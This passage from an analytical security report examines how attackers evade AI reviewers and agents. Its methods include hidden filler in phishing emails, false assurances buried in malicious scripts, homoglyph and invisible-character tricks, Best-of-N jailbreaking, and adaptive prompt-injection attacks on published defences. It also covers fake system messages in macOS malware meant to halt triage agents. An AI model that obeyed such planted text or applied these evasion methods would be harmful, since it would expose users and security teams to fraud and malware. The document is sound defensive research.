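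In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber found a similar weakness in Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network. Appending certain strings of characters to malware made the product accept it as harmless. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, against 50% in Cylance's own tests. In a summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight claims that the method worked on close to 90% of 384 malware samples. Cylance patched the product within three days of learning about the flaw, but the CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to still leave attackers enough room to tamper.

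### What changes with a language model

In a language model, the effect of each word depends on everything around it, so nobody can calculate in advance how many innocent words will cancel out a suspicious link. The added words may even count against the sender. A naive Bayes filter would give a passage from a novel the same score in any email, but a language model may rate a message about health insurance as more suspicious because the passage doesn't belong there.

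A language model can still miss harmful material in a very long file. If the file exceeds the model's context window, other software has to cut it, and may remove the harmful lines before the model assesses it.

Even when everything fits, the harmful lines may have too little influence on the answer. Language models combine information through a calculation called attention, which gives each token a share of influence on the next step. In the standard form these shares add up to one:

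share of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

If one incriminating token scores 5 points higher than every other token, it gets about 60% of the influence among 100 others, but only about 0.15% among 100,000. If it scores 15 points higher, it gets 97% even among 100,000. A real model repeats the calculation many times with different scores, so the example cannot be used to predict the length at which a particular model fails. It shows why a mass of irrelevant text can greatly reduce the influence of a few important lines, and why those lines can keep their influence if the model gives them high enough scores.

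### Newsletters and a novel in phishing emails

Spammers still use harmless filler, but now they usually hide it from the recipient. Security companies call this text salting. Barracuda reported in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) that it had detected more than a million attacks since April in a campaign that promised rewards and gift cards from retailers. The company adds that generative AI makes such filler easy to produce and vary.

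The figure counts emails that Barracuda caught, so it measures how often attackers try the method, not how often it works. According to Хакер's *Спам-фильтры на основе ИИ можно обмануть с помощью старого трюка* (2026), a Russian account of the same findings, traditional email security mostly copes with the trick by removing hidden elements or comparing the source code with what the recipient will see. Some newer AI tools skip that step and read the visible text and the source code as one sequence, so the model can't always tell which words a person would see.

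In *Too salty to handle*, researchers at Cisco Talos, part of the technology company Cisco, gave GPT-4o mini the source code of a phishing email about an expiring password and asked it to label the email's intent and sentiment. Adding a little hidden text changed the sentiment from "neutral" to "positive" and the intent from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". Cisco Talos describes this as evading detection, but it tested only one email on one small model and did not ask the model whether the email was phishing. The changed labels could mislead a detection system that relied on them, though perhaps not one that also checked the email's links.

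The best-documented attempts to deceive AI reviewers are those Bertiger and Wescott described for Sublime Security in May 2026. In one email, the sender claimed that the recipient's cloud storage was about to expire, and hid the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in the source code at a font size of zero. Bertiger and Wescott traced the text to a public archive of marketing emails and think the sender chose it because the original newsletter had got past spam filters.

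The other email posed as a health insurance notice and hid a scene from an online romance novel in text almost the same colour as the background. In the scene, colleagues discuss how to improve an information guide. The hidden passage that Bertiger and Wescott print has only about 340 words, though press reports described it as a whole novel. Bertiger and Wescott suspect the sender wanted the model to mistake the email for a story sent through a subscription service such as Substack.

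A passage that short can't overflow a context window or bury a link. It could only affect what kind of email the model took the message to be, which is much closer to the original good-word attack. Bertiger and Wescott think this could change the verdict if the hidden text were rich enough and the other warning signs weak enough. The other signs were strong in both emails. The storage email, for instance, came from a first-time sender and combined urgent language with suspicious links. Sublime's product flagged both emails, and its AI analyst identified the story as irrelevant text meant to evade filters.

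In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott says "We did not see it work," though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had observed "a few dozen" cases, but their share of traffic can't be calculated without the total volume of mail. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* gives a share of less than 1% of the traffic Sublime sees, but it misapplies that figure, which Bertiger and Wescott gave for the "ignore previous instructions" attack. How common hidden filler is among phishing emails in general remains unknown.

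### Cloudflare's study of malicious scripts

Computer code can contain far more harmless material than an email can, because ordinary programs often include huge libraries that other people wrote. Cloudflare (2026), which runs customers' programs on its own network, has published the largest test of how this affects language models.

In March 2026, Cloudflare researchers were investigating a surge in scripts that used the company's service to relay other internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI code reviewers. The notices described the script as a legitimate private project with standard, harmless code, and made similar claims in Spanish, Croatian, Estonian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Cloudflare classes them as indirect prompt injection, although the notice it published contains assurances but no instructions.

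The researchers first put such notices into excerpts of about 2,000 tokens. Large numbers of notices raised the detection rate for most of the cheaper models tested. But a real reviewer would see the whole script, and attackers might scatter their comments through it. The researchers therefore took 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare's systems had blocked as malicious or abusive. About half were phishing pages, a third relayed traffic, and the rest abused the service for file hosting or streaming. They made 23 versions of each script, with up to 1,000 comments at random points between statements, and asked each model whether the script was malicious.

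Cloudflare lists seven unnamed models, three "frontier" (the developers' most capable) and four "non-frontier" (faster and cheaper). The total of 18,400 calls doesn't match this list, since running 100 scripts in 23 versions each on seven models would give 16,100. Eight models would give 18,400, so Cloudflare may have left one model out of its tables or run one of them twice.

| Model | Flagged, no comments | Flagged, 20 comments | Flagged, 1,000 comments |
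|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments sharply reduced detection in one model, Non-frontier 1, and slightly reduced it in another. The other five did as well as before or better. The average detection rate across the seven models fell only from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments, the average rose to 74.6%, which Cloudflare attributes to most models treating the repetition as a sign of fraud.

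Some of that rise may come from the way Cloudflare counted. At 1,000 comments, models including Frontier 1 and Frontier 3 sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of at least one of its tables and does not say how many there were. If Frontier 1 flagged the same 67 scripts as before but gave no usable answer on 12 of the scripts it had previously missed, its detection rate would be 67 out of 88, or 76%, which is the published figure. A system that fails open, letting a script through when it gets no verdict, would stop no more scripts than before.

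Cloudflare also translated the comments into Estonian, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. At 1,000 comments, Russian had the strongest effect. Non-frontier 3 flagged 82% of the scripts with Russian comments, compared with 68% for English, and described the Russian text as an indicator of social engineering. Non-frontier 2 flagged scripts most often when the comments were in English. Compared with English comments, Estonian ones made five of the seven models slightly less likely to flag a script, by at most six percentage points, and the other two more likely.

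Cloudflare calls these differences "stereotypes", but most of the numbers don't support that. For example, it reports that Frontier 2 had a distinct bias against Chinese and Arabic, but the model flagged 68% of the scripts with English comments, 69% with Chinese and 67% with Arabic, which is a difference from English of one script in 100 for each language.

### The "bypass zone"

Cloudflare's most striking claim is that deceptive comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. It calls this range the "bypass zone" and gives these results for the English comments:

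| Comments as a share of the file | Valid answers | Flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

There is no row for 10% to 25%, and Cloudflare gives no reason for the gap.

The table's rows contain different mixes of scripts, so they don't establish that a subtle lie lowers detection by 14 points and a blatant one exposes the attacker, as they appear to. Twenty comments totalling 4,000 characters make up about 4% of a script of 100,000 characters but only about 0.1% of a script of 3 million. Low shares therefore occur mostly in large files and high shares in small ones. This difference in file size matters, as Cloudflare's results by file size show.

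| File size | Scripts | Flagged, no comments | Flagged, 1 comment | Flagged, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The models missed most of the largest files even without added comments. Weighting each row by its number of scripts compares the same 100 scripts in each condition and removes the 14-point drop. Detection is then about 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with twenty.

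Differences in file size alone could produce the drop. Without comments, the models flagged 17.6% of the files over 3 MB and about 91% of the rest. If comments had no effect, the models would flag 53.3% of a group in which 51% of the files were over 3 MB, and 53.3% is the rate Cloudflare reports for its bypass zone. Files over 3 MB make up a third of the whole collection and could plausibly make up half of the group with the lowest comment shares. Cloudflare has not published the mix of file sizes, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

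The same problem affects the other end of the table, because comments can make up over a quarter of a file only if the file is fairly small, and the models already caught nearly all the small files. In files under 100 KB, adding twenty comments raised detection from 94.1% to 99.0%. The comments may therefore make the models somewhat more likely to flag a file, but the effect is much smaller than the jump from 67.3% to 98.9% suggests.

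The comments may also have helped attackers a little in the largest files, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3%. This result covers only 33 scripts, and Cloudflare reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so chance could account for much of the drop. If the effect is real, it would have made little difference to an attacker whose file already had an 82% chance of passing.

### Why the models missed the large files

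Cloudflare concludes that burying malicious code works better than lying about it, and its size table supports the comparison. It is less clear why the models failed. Their context windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB of code, so no model could read a whole file over 3 MB. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts for at least some models. If they cut the malicious lines, those models could not have found them.

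Cloudflare says that models also missed malicious code that fitted within the window, such as a few lines inside a large library that sent stolen data to the messaging service Telegram. That would be the dilution effect from the attention formula. Cloudflare's tables don't separate files that a model read in full from those it read in part, so they can't show how often this happened. The distinction would matter to an operator because splitting a file into sections and reviewing each one would solve the problem of cut text, at a higher cost, but attackers could still bury a few lines within a section.

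The size table also compares different scripts, so the large ones may have been harder to judge for reasons other than size, such as the kind of abuse they involved. A stronger test would be to add increasing amounts of library code to one malicious script and check whether the same model stops detecting it.

The study included no harmless scripts either, so its best result is hard to interpret. Non-frontier 1 flagged 90% of the original scripts and missed only about ten, so it must have flagged at least about 23 of the 33 largest. Yet its context window, the smallest in the study, could hold at most about an eighth of each of those. It may have found real evidence in that fraction, or it may flag almost any large script, harmless or not, and would then raise many false alarms in practice.

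### How far Cloudflare and Thornton disagree

Thornton found that deceptive comments had no significant effect in short programs, while Cloudflare's headline figures suggest that a few comments can cut detection substantially. Most of this conflict disappears once the bypass zone is rejected. Thornton's programs typically had 15 to 60 lines, so they should be compared with Cloudflare's smallest scripts, where one comment left detection almost unchanged and twenty raised it. Cloudflare's claim about scripts with less than 1% comments would not contradict Thornton even if it were correct, since comments in programs as short as Thornton's almost always take up more than 1% of the text.

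The tasks also differed. Thornton asked models to find a mistake in a program that might have an honest purpose, whereas Cloudflare asked whether the program was abusive. An assurance that a script is "a legitimate private project" is about its purpose, which is less directly visible in code than a missing safety check. In small files, Cloudflare's models were no easier to mislead, although one might expect them to be for this reason.

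Non-frontier 1 is a real exception to Thornton's suggestion that language models trained to follow instructions generally resist deceptive comments. None of the eight models he tested lost more than about four percentage points, but this one lost 23. Cloudflare does not say how many individual verdicts changed in each direction, but the model originally missed only about ten scripts, so it could have gained at most about ten detections. Even in that least favourable case, with 33 detections lost and 10 gained, the test Thornton used gives a p-value of about 0.0006, which would remain significant after correcting for the seven models examined.

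The two studies disagree about whether to delete comments before review. Cloudflare calls deleting them "trivial but highly effective" without presenting a test of it. Thornton advises against it because one model did slightly worse, which could have been chance. Even if deleting comments helps, it would leave library code in place, where Cloudflare's models failed most often.

Thornton's explanation, that models can compare a comment with the code beside it, may account for the exception. A model that has read only an eighth of a file can't make that comparison if the harmful lines are in the rest. Its judgment then rests only on general suspicion, which an assurance might be enough to remove. The result for Non-frontier 1 and the small decline in files over 3 MB both fit this explanation, but Cloudflare does not break down that model's losses by file size. If they came mainly from the large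 files, false assurances and large amounts of harmless code would be more dangerous together than either is alone.

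## Unusual inputs and repeated testing

The false assurances, newsletters and library code described so far were all ordinary text. An attacker can also write words in forms that were uncommon in the model's training data, such as odd spellings, rare languages or invisible characters. A single change seldom works, but a program can produce thousands of variants, and a reviewer that stops 99 in 100 will eventually let one through.

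### How altered spelling changes the tokens

A tokeniser, the program that cuts a prompt into tokens, uses a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from fragments that occur often in a large sample of text, so a common word usually has its own token, while the tokeniser splits a rare word into several.

Suppose a tokeniser's vocabulary contains only "parcel", "par", "cel" and every individual character. The tokeniser turns "parcel" into one token. If the writer replaces the Latin "e" with the Cyrillic "е", which looks the same in most fonts, the tokeniser splits the word into "par", "c", "е" and "l". A person sees the same word both times, but the model receives one number in the first case and four other numbers in the second.

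The model can often still work out the meaning, because its training text included misspellings and mixed alphabets. But it learned about fake parcel fees mostly from texts with the usual spelling, so the altered word may have less effect on its decision. The substitution can also give a reviewer that detects it another reason to flag the email, because honest companies rarely mix two alphabets in one word.

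In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) altered the text of 159 requests for forbidden help by randomly changing capital letters, scrambling the letters in words and replacing single characters. They kept sending new versions of each request until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 versions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when the researchers sent each one once in plain spelling, and to 78% when they sent up to 10,000 altered versions.

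Repetition alone does not explain that rise. The researchers also sent the same requests up to 500 times without altering them, and in the three models they compared, the altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the unaltered ones. No particular alteration seemed responsible, and Hughes and colleagues attribute the effect to the variety of the inputs. When they sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

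These models are now old, and the experiment tested whether they would give forbidden help, not whether they would misjudge an email.

### Invisible characters, rare languages and text in images

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters that take up no space on the screen. Many have legitimate uses. In Persian, for example, one controls whether neighbouring letters join. A tokeniser turns these characters into tokens like any others, so an attacker can put one inside a word to change how the tokeniser splits it. Unicode also has invisible counterparts of the English letters, which can spell out a whole message that people can't see.

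Such a message is harder for a person to find than the tiny or faint text in earlier examples, because it may be invisible even in the email's source code. But software can find it easily, and an operator can remove most invisible characters before the review.

Attackers can exploit a different weakness by using rare languages and encodings. A language model learns many languages and codes from its general training text. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to train it to refuse harmful requests and resist deception, and most of these are probably in common languages and plain spelling. The model may therefore understand a message in Estonian or Base64 (a code that writes any data as letters and digits) without applying everything it learned in safety training.

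Recent evidence suggests that these disguises add little against a reviewer. In Cloudflare's study of malicious scripts, translating the deceptive comments into Estonian made little difference. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a program searched for successful injections and tried several encodings, misspellings and languages. Yet the successful examples published from this search are in readable English, and most resemble routine administrative notices.

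Images raise a similar problem, because a model does not receive the words in a picture as the tokens it would get from typed text, and what it learned from written examples may only partly carry over. Hughes and colleagues put their requests into images with varied fonts, colours and positions, and succeeded with 56% of them on OpenAI's GPT-4o after 7,200 tries. Altered text worked better on that model, succeeding with 87% of requests.

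Agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface work largely from pictures of the screen. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that, in a more recent test by the security firm Gray Swan, most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness to prompt injection appeared when it worked this way. The test does not isolate the effect of images, since an agent with a mouse and keyboard also has more ways to go wrong.

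### Strings that a program finds by search

An attacker can use a search program to find text that works. The program changes a piece of text, scores the model's response by how close it comes to the desired one, keeps the changes that help and repeats. It selects text only by its effect on the model, so the result may look like nonsense to a person. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the program can choose from 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, and training can cover almost none of them.

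The searches that produce such nonsense take many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find an ending of only 20 tokens. The method also relies on gradients, which are calculations inside the model that show how a small change to the input would affect the answer. Only someone with a copy of the model can make these calculations. Nasr and colleagues call attacks of this kind unreliable even with that access.

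The search worked better when a second language model proposed the changes in whole sentences. This method needed no access to the target's internals and typically found a working text within dozens of queries. The results read like normal prose, so a filter that looks for gibberish would miss them.

A search for attacks depends heavily on how each attempt is scored. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt worked, the program can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure, and the search becomes little better than random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another language model read the target's output and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. In a separate experiment, they trained an attacking model against a defence called Data Sentinel. The attacking model did poorly at first, then improved rapidly once it had found a few texts that partly worked.

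Scores can also mislead the attacker. Against another defence, the attacking model learned to keep repeating a phrase, which earned high scores but showed little about whether the defence was weak.

### What repetition does

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

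chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Cutting the chance per try to 0.1% raises the number of tries needed to reach 63% from about 100 to about 1,000, so a persistent attacker can still succeed.

In practice, an attacker's repeated tries are seldom independent. If an attacker sends the same text to a reviewer that always gives the same answer to the same input, 100 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes any claim about repeated attacks conditional on the tries really differing, which requires randomness in either the attacker's text or the target's response.

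Targets also differ in difficulty. Suppose that 10 out of 100 requests each succeed on one try in ten, and the other 90 never succeed. The average success rate per try is 1%, as before. After 100 tries at each request, nearly all of the 10 weak ones have succeeded, so the attacker has succeeded with about 10% of the requests, not the 63% given by the formula. Applying the formula to the average rate overstates the effect of repetition whenever difficulty varies.

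Measured success rates flatten as attempts increase. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan in which strong injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten, close to the measured rate, but 99% after 100.

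Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law:

−ln(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The researchers' attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded with 41% of requests after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. Those two results give a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the negative logarithm of the success rate. The success rate keeps rising, but each further gain takes many more tries. From the first 1,000 tries, the researchers could predict the rate after 7,200 or 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, though their predictions were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

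Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. His explanation starts from the unequal difficulty of requests:

share still refused after N tries = average over all requests of (1 − p for that request)^N

The easy requests succeed early, and progress then depends on the hard ones. If the logarithm of p, the chance that a single try succeeds, roughly follows a bell curve across requests, the exponent slowly rises as the number of tries, N, grows. A fixed exponent would then underestimate the success rate of a very persistent attacker, which fits the low predictions by Hughes and colleagues. Biroli's theory predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on no more than 100. But the tests covered only five small open models, and most of the tests added noise to the numbers inside the model, which a customer of a commercial service can't do.

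Under both accounts, the success rate after one try is a poor guide to the rate after many. Two reviewers could each pass 1% of attacks, one because every attack has a small chance of getting through on each try and the other because a few attacks always get through. Repeating attacks would defeat the first reviewer much more often than the second, but a criminal who knew which attacks worked on the second could get through whenever they used them.

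### Early tests with new attacks

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported how much a test result could depend on the choice of attacks. Its paper, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, describes tests of an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a simulated office where it carried out a user's tasks and encountered instructions planted in emails, files and websites. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted instructions.

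The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on others, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which the testers had not used to develop them. A criminal might therefore succeed without knowing much about the target system.

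CAISI also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% after six attempts, so some combinations of task and attack must have been much more resistant than others.

### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the same approach to 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed collections of known attacks or with general search programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues designed or tuned their attacks for each defence and used a large computing budget.

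They tested seven of the defences in AgentDojo with several models. In this table, the fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard injection, and the adaptive attack is the search with a language model, limited to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
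| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | A separate model looks for injections | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
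| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a different task and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show why fixed attacks are a poor test. The standard injection never succeeded against this model, even with no defence, so a developer could have added any of the seven defences and reported a perfect score. But the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of the scenarios.

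Attacks also defeated the other five defences. Three of these, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. Attacks succeeded in every case against the first two and in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, compared with the 2% originally reported. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, failed in 98% of cases. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word and a simple task, and treats the input as dangerous if the model fails to repeat the word. The attackers found texts that passed this check but still changed what the main model did.

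Keeping the details of the MELON defence secret gave it a little protection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and in 95% when it had a description of how the defence worked.

The paper gives good evidence that none of the defences is robust, but it goes too far in saying that the prompting defences add nothing. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 28 percentage points less often with spotlighting than with no defence. The difference may be luck, because the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs. They believe a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

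Some filters made the agent much less able to complete its tasks. The agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its AgentDojo tasks without a defence, but only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. The researchers left out designs that fix the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would certainly have failed against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios.

Human testers did better than the search. More than 500 people joined an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%.

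That comparison favours the humans, since it pits as many as several hundred people against a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Most submissions failed. For example, only 0.2% to 0.3% of injections worked against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching. A tester who tried a few dozen injections would probably have concluded that the system was safe.

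All these attacks aimed to make a model take an action or give a forbidden answer. A reviewer that only returns a verdict is a different target. The closest evidence on such reviewers is the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which false code descriptions got past AI reviewers when a language model revised them after each rejection.

### Success rates in recent system cards

AI developers publish results of such tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards give unusually detailed figures for prompt injection. The last column is calculated from the single-try rate using the formula for independent tries.

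| Model and test | Who tested | One try | Many tries | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Published by Anthropic | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, joint benchmark | Published by Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, joint benchmark | Published by Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

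The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without those safeguards, so the agent's environment mattered far more than the safeguards did.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 results and Anthropic's figures for competing models. After 15 tries, attacks had succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, it developed the test with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. The test covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks.

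A fixed set of attacks, however large, doesn't adapt to a particular model's weaknesses. On the joint benchmark, single attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but VentureBeat reports a 7.03% success rate in a coding environment for Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan. Safeguards reduced that to 2.09%. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but the 0.2% for Opus 5 probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

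Opus 5 also did well in a test that looks harder. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Professional testers had attacked Opus 4.8 in a set of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. But a system that fails in 2.3% of scenarios would have a 5% chance of passing all 129. The result rules out a high failure rate in scenarios like these, but not a low one that criminals could exploit by repeating their attacks.

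The newest cards suggest that this progress has continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the model matched or improved on Opus 5 in every injection test it reports. Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic built for quick and repetitive work, largely matched the company's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Help Net Security notes that it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. An operator who reviews millions of emails has good reason to use a cheap, fast model, so results for models like Haiku may be a better guide to how everyday reviewers perform than results for Opus.

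In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models newer than any of these.

### What limits real criminals

The researchers in these experiments could query their target freely and see how it responded. The sender of the parcel email usually can't do that, and doesn't know which model the employer uses, what instructions it follows or what other checks surround it. CAISI found that new attacks can work in settings their authors never saw, but its testers had access to the model.

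The sender of a fraudulent email gets little feedback, and gets it late. If the employee clicks the payment link, the sender learns that the email got through, but no click could mean either that the reviewer stopped the email or that the employee ignored it. A search program can do little with such limited feedback. Even the attacker in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, who learned at once whether the filter had blocked a message, needed a huge number of tests to find the best words. Some criminals look for faster feedback by submitting their material to public scanning services.

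If an attacker sends the same email to 10,000 employees, a consistent reviewer will pass or block nearly all the copies together, so they don't count as 10,000 independent tries. Varying each copy creates more chances, but it also leaves the system's operator with thousands of related failed attempts to examine, any of which might expose the campaign.

A customer who wants an AI service to help with a crime can test many prompts quickly, because the service answers each one within seconds. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on an attack against GPT-4o that made 100 tries per request and succeeded on half the requests. But the customer needs an account, and the provider can watch for repeated attempts. Suppose each try has an independent 1% chance of success and the provider blocks an account after five failures. The customer would then need 100 tries, spread over about 20 accounts, for a 63%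 chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider can link those accounts through a payment card or a recognisable pattern of requests, it may stop the customer sooner.

Criminals can avoid most of these limits by practising on their own copy of an open model, or on a review product they have bought, where nobody will block them and they can see every response. However, the text they find may not work on the real target. Even when Hughes and colleagues sent successful jailbreaks to the same model again, four out of five failed.

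## Preventing the system from reaching a verdict

An attacker may need many attempts to find wording that makes a model classify a phishing email as harmless. If the operator has set the mail system to fail open, meaning that it delivers emails when the check fails, it is easier for the attacker to stop the model from returning a usable verdict. The model may refuse the task, abandon it halfway, give an answer the software can't read, or take too long, and the email gets through without the model ever classifying it as harmless.

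### False error messages in Gaslight

*macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report by the security company SentinelOne's research group, SentinelLABS, describes the most elaborate known attempt, made by a program that steals data from Apple computers. Someone uploaded the program to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and SentinelLABS noticed it after Apple added it in early June to the malware list built into macOS. The program can copy browser data, records of typed commands and the file where macOS stores passwords. It also lets its operator control the computer remotely through the messaging service Telegram.

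Some security teams use an agent for triage, the first sorting of suspicious files. The agent opens a file with a tool, and the tool's output goes into the prompt between markers. The malware Gaslight contains 38 false system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in total, surrounded by imitations of these markers. The model may then treat the file as having ended and the messages as coming from the system it runs on.

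Some of the messages report expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk or repeated operation failures. Others give false warnings about injection vulnerabilities and the results of static analysis. SentinelLABS believes the attackers wanted the agent to stop, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. Skynet, by contrast, dictated a verdict with its instruction to report no malware.

Stopping would be sensible if the disk really were full. If the agent stopped, the software managing it would receive a partial report or a notice that the job had failed. If the software retried the job, the agent would read the same messages again. If it recorded the job as finished, the file would leave the queue without a proper analysis. Ordinary software can check whether a disk is full without asking a language model, so the trick depends on the agent learning about the state of its own system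 from text that an attacker can imitate.

SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and does not report testing the messages against a working analysis tool. It found that no static engine on VirusTotal had flagged the file by 23 June. This is not evidence that the messages work, because static engines can miss a new program whether or not it contains text for language models.

SentinelLABS attributes the program Gaslight with high confidence to a group of Mac attacks aligned with North Korea. Apple's detection rule for Gaslight belongs to a family of rules, BONZAI, that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. A related program matches a second Apple rule that SentinelLABS links to the same country. The published evidence therefore depends on earlier attributions of similar programs and does not include the false messages.

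### Refusals that look like successful answers

A model trained to refuse forbidden requests may also refuse to review an email that contains one. The email's words can trigger a misuse classifier too.

A refusal can reach the operator's software in different forms. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, a model that declines a task by itself returns ordinary text, so the software might receive a polite sentence instead of a verdict. If a classifier intervenes, the answer breaks off and a separate field gives "refusal" as the reason. Inputs that fail certain other checks produce an error code.

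The classifier's refusals arrive with the web's standard code for a successful response, so an operator who monitors only the error rate would miss them. When a customer submits a batch, the service also lists refused items among those that succeeded.

Suppose a mail system quarantines an email if the verdict field contains "phishing" and delivers it otherwise. The system will deliver every email for which the model refuses to give a verdict. If it instead delivered an email only when the field contained "harmless", it would quarantine those emails. The two rules have the same effect whenever the model returns a valid verdict, so a test on ordinary mail would not reveal the difference.

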